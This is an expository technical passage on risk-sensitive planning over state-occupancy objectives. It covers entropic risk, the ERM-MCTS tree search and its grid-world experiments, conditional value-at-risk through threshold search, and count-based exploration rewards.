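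That is one of the examples in the work of Folch and colleagues, whose method of re-planning before each move takes much less computation than searching over individual trajectories. But it uses only the average of future visits, so it can't distinguish a random plan from a deterministic one with the same average. In the infinite-horizon version of the three-state process, for example, an agent that starts in s_1 could balance its expected visits by going to s_2 with probability 0.62 each time. The method rates this plan as highly as one that balances the visits on every run. Re-planning corrects some of the resulting imbalance after each move.

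### The entropic risk measure

A plan with a low average cost can still go very badly on a few runs. In the room example from the first section, a robot risks permanent damage on the way to one of the rooms. Suppose trying to reach it leads to a cost of 0.2 with probability 0.9 and 0.9 with probability 0.1, while staying away always costs 0.4. The dangerous plan has the lower average cost, 0.27, but a cautious owner might still prefer the safe one.

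The risk-averse version, which Santos and colleagues published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, scores a policy by its entropic risk

ERM_β = (1/β) log E[ exp(β f(d̂)) ], with β > 0.

For small β, the entropic risk is approximately the mean cost plus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, it approaches the worst possible cost. The safe plan has an entropic risk of 0.4 for every β. The dangerous plan has an entropic risk of 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.49 at β = 5, so the preferred plan changes from the dangerous one to the safe one at about β = 3.4.

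Santos and colleagues reduce this problem to the occupancy MDP by proving that corresponding policies have equally distributed final costs, which covers other risk measures too. For entropic risk, a shorter argument is enough. Since β is positive and the logarithm is increasing, a policy minimises the entropic risk exactly when it minimises

E[ exp(β f(d̂_H)) ].

This is an ordinary single-trial objective with exp(βf) in place of f, so the original equivalence theorem applies once we replace the final cost in the occupancy MDP. Some optimal policy therefore depends only on s and o and never randomises. If a policy's expected exponential cost is at most 1 + ε times the lowest attainable, its entropic risk is within ε/β of the optimum.

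We can also write the Bellman equation in terms of the risk itself:

V_t(s,o) = min_a (1/β) log Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) exp( β V_{t+1}(s', o + γ^t e_{s,a}) ).

In the occupancy MDP, the parameter β is the same at every step because the discount affects only the update of o. In an ordinary discounted MDP with entropic risk, the corresponding parameter at step t is βγ^t, so the agent becomes less cautious as the discount weight falls.

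The exponential form is less suitable for bounding the truncation error, because the Lipschitz constant of exp(βf) can grow exponentially with β. Applying the truncation bound directly to the entropic risk, as in the section on the 2025 reduction, avoids this problem.

### Tree search for entropic risk

Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, developed a tree search called ERM-MCTS for this type of objective. It replaces the average cost of each action with an estimate of its entropic risk. In the occupancy MDP, it selects the action that minimises

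(1/β) log( (1/N_a) Σ_i exp(β x_i) ) − θ √( √N / N_a ),

where x_1, x_2, … are the final costs sampled after taking action a in the current augmented state, N and N_a are the visit counts as before, and θ controls exploration. The algorithm tries every untried action first. Each iteration runs to step H and stores the final cost for every action on its path.

The estimated risk at the root provably converges to the optimal risk when states and actions are discrete, the starting state is fixed, costs lie between −R and R, and the exploration constants are suitable. For a single decision, Santos and colleagues bound the error after n iterations by a term of order exp(2βR)/√n. Search over several steps also converges at a rate of 1/√n, with a constant that grows with β. With R = 1 and β = 25, the exponential factor is about 5 × 10^21, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number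 of iterations.

They also compared ERM-MCTS with an earlier tree search by Hayes and colleagues, adapted to minimise the expected exponential cost. The task was to pack bins, and the agent could crush or spill items. Over 500 episodes with 5,000 iterations, each method had 40 accidents at β = 1. At β = 25, ERM-MCTS had 7 and the other method had 5, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Taking the logarithm made little difference in this task, which is consistent with the two objectives being equivalent.

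The logarithm matters numerically when β is very large. At β = 1,000, the exponential of a cost of 1 is about 10^434, which exceeds the largest 64-bit floating-point number, about 10^308. The logarithm also keeps the estimates on the same scale as f, which makes the exploration bonus easier to set.

### Experiments with risk aversion

For ordinary linear costs, where exact solutions were available, ERM-MCTS produced costs that closely matched the optimal policy's in a four-state environment. For the other tasks, Santos and colleagues had no baseline and compared only different values of β.

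In the largest exploration task, the agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 squares of difficult terrain. When it tries to leave such a square, it has a 10% chance of getting stuck. Once stuck, it has a 1% chance of getting free at each step, so it stays there for about 100 steps on average, unless the run ends first. Runs last 200 steps, with γ = 0.99. The imitation task uses the same grid with runs of 99 steps, and the demonstrator visits difficult squares without getting stuck. Both tasks use 128 runs for each β and 1,024 iterations per step.

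| Task | β | Mean cost | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.93 |
| Exploration | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Imitation | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.81 |
| Imitation | 1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| Imitation | 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |

In the exploration task, raising β from 0.001 to 1,000 nearly halved the worst cost but increased the mean by about 80%. At β = 1,000, the agent moved to a corner without difficult terrain. At β = 1, the mean was 0.177, close to the nearly risk-neutral result at β = 0.001, which is unsurprising because the variance term adds little for costs on this scale.

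The most cautious agent in the imitation task avoided difficult squares for the first 40 steps and visited them later. Santos and colleagues attribute this to discounting, because getting stuck late in a run has less effect on the occupancy.

In a third task, the agent collects two resources on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding enemies. At β = 0.125 and β = 1, it usually did well but sometimes lost to an enemy. At β = 8, it never lost to an enemy, but in 82% of runs it brought home either nothing or only the less valuable resource. With no defeats in 128 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of defeat is 2.3%. The truncation bound doesn't apply to this task because the objective includes the square root of a discounted reward. The square root has infinite slope at zero, so the objective has no Lipschitz constant.

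Very large values of β may also make the search more cautious than the objective requires. With n samples, the estimated entropic risk is never above the largest sampled cost and never more than (log n)/β below it. At β = 1,000 and n = 1,024, that gap is at most 0.007. An action's estimated risk therefore depends almost entirely on its worst simulation, even if the high cost came from a bad exploratory move later in that simulation.

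Such moves are common with the settings in these experiments. If the search has tried four actions equally often after 1,024 iterations, each has a bonus of √2 · √(32/256) = 0.5, which is larger than most of the cost differences the search has to detect. More iterations reduce the share of bad exploratory moves, but at β = 1,000 a single simulation whose cost is 0.1 higher than the others' counts as much as e^100 of them. Part of the increase in mean cost could therefore come from the search and not from risk aversion. Exact solutions of smaller non-linear problems would help separate the two effects.

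### Conditional value-at-risk

Santos and colleagues leave conditional value-at-risk to future work. The occupancy MDP can handle it with the method that Bäuerle and Ott used for accumulated costs. For each threshold b, we solve one occupancy MDP with the final cost max(0, f − b). We then choose the b with the lowest total

b + E[max(0, f(d̂_H) − b)] / α,

where α is the share of outcomes that count as worst.

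The room example shows why one value of b isn't enough. Let α = 0.2. At b = 0.2, the formula gives 0.55 for the dangerous plan and 1.2 for the safe one, so the dangerous plan looks better. At b = 0.4, it gives 0.65 for the dangerous plan and 0.4 for the safe one. The lowest value overall is 0.4, so the safe plan is optimal.

The entropic risk has a similar form,

ERM_β = min_λ { λ + E[exp(β(f − λ)) − 1] / β },

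but it doesn't require a search. Since exp(β(f − λ)) = exp(−βλ) · exp(βf), changing λ multiplies the expected exponential cost of every policy by the same factor. The same policy is therefore best for every λ. With max(0, f − b), the threshold can't be factored out in this way.

The best total for each b can have several local minima, so the search should cover the whole range of costs. A grid is enough, because raising b by δ increases the total by at most δ. For costs between 0 and 1, about 100 values of b give a result within 0.01 of the optimum if the planner solves each problem accurately. The agent must keep the chosen b for the whole run. Choosing b with tree search requires a good estimate of the cost from the starting state for every b, not just a good first action.

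### Learning without a simulator

An agent without a simulator could learn one from experience. The update rule for o is already known, so the agent only needs to estimate the transition probabilities of the original world, as in an ordinary MDP. If the estimated next-state distribution for every state-action pair is within total variation distance ε of the true one, the expected final cost of any policy under the learned simulator differs from its true value by at most Hε(f_max − f_min).

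The agent could also learn a policy or value function directly from complete runs. A table with one entry per augmented state would be of little use, because at γ = 0.9 the agent rarely encounters the same running occupancy twice after the first few steps. It has to generalise between similar occupancies. If f has Lipschitz constant L and the absolute differences between two running occupancies at the same step add up to δ, their optimal values satisfy

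|V_t(s,o) − V_t(s,o')| ≤ L δ (1−γ)/(1−γ^H).

At step H, this follows from the definition of L. At earlier steps, any action adds the same amount to both occupancies, and neither averaging over next states nor minimising over actions can increase the largest difference. A neural network that gives similar predictions for similar occupancies therefore suits these objectives.

DηN, the agent that Ávila Pires and colleagues trained to play Pong, learns in a related way. It uses deep reinforcement learning to estimate the distribution of future rewards, and takes the stock as an additional input. For a single-trial objective, a network would need the whole running occupancy as input, or a shorter summary if the objective allows one.

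Methods that reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states come closer to learning from visit counts. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) considers two such rewards. One is proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to the state the agent enters, and the other is 1 for the first visit to a state and 0 afterwards. These rewards change during a run only because the counts change, so the paper calls the counts sufficient statistics for them. Once the state includes the counts, each reward is a fixed function of the augmented state and the next state.

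If the counts start at zero in each run and include the current visit, the undiscounted sum of the square-root rewards is a function of the final counts. A state with N visits contributes

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N,

up to a constant factor. Each further visit adds less, so even visits score higher. Ten visits split equally between two states give a total of 6.46, while ten visits to one state give 5.02. Maximising this reward is therefore a single-trial problem with undiscounted counts.

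We can construct a similar step cost for the entropy of visits to states in a run with T visits. When the agent visits a state for the Nth time, we charge

( N log N − (N−1) log(N−1) ) / T.

These charges sum to the final negative entropy plus the constant log T. The charge is zero for the first visit to a state, 1.39/T for the second and 1.91/T for the third. Each charge depends only on the count of the state the agent has just entered, but the agent needs the other counts to choose well, because they determine the charges for entering other states. A learning algorithm that observes the world state and all the counts can therefore train on this objective with a charge at every step and without a simulator.
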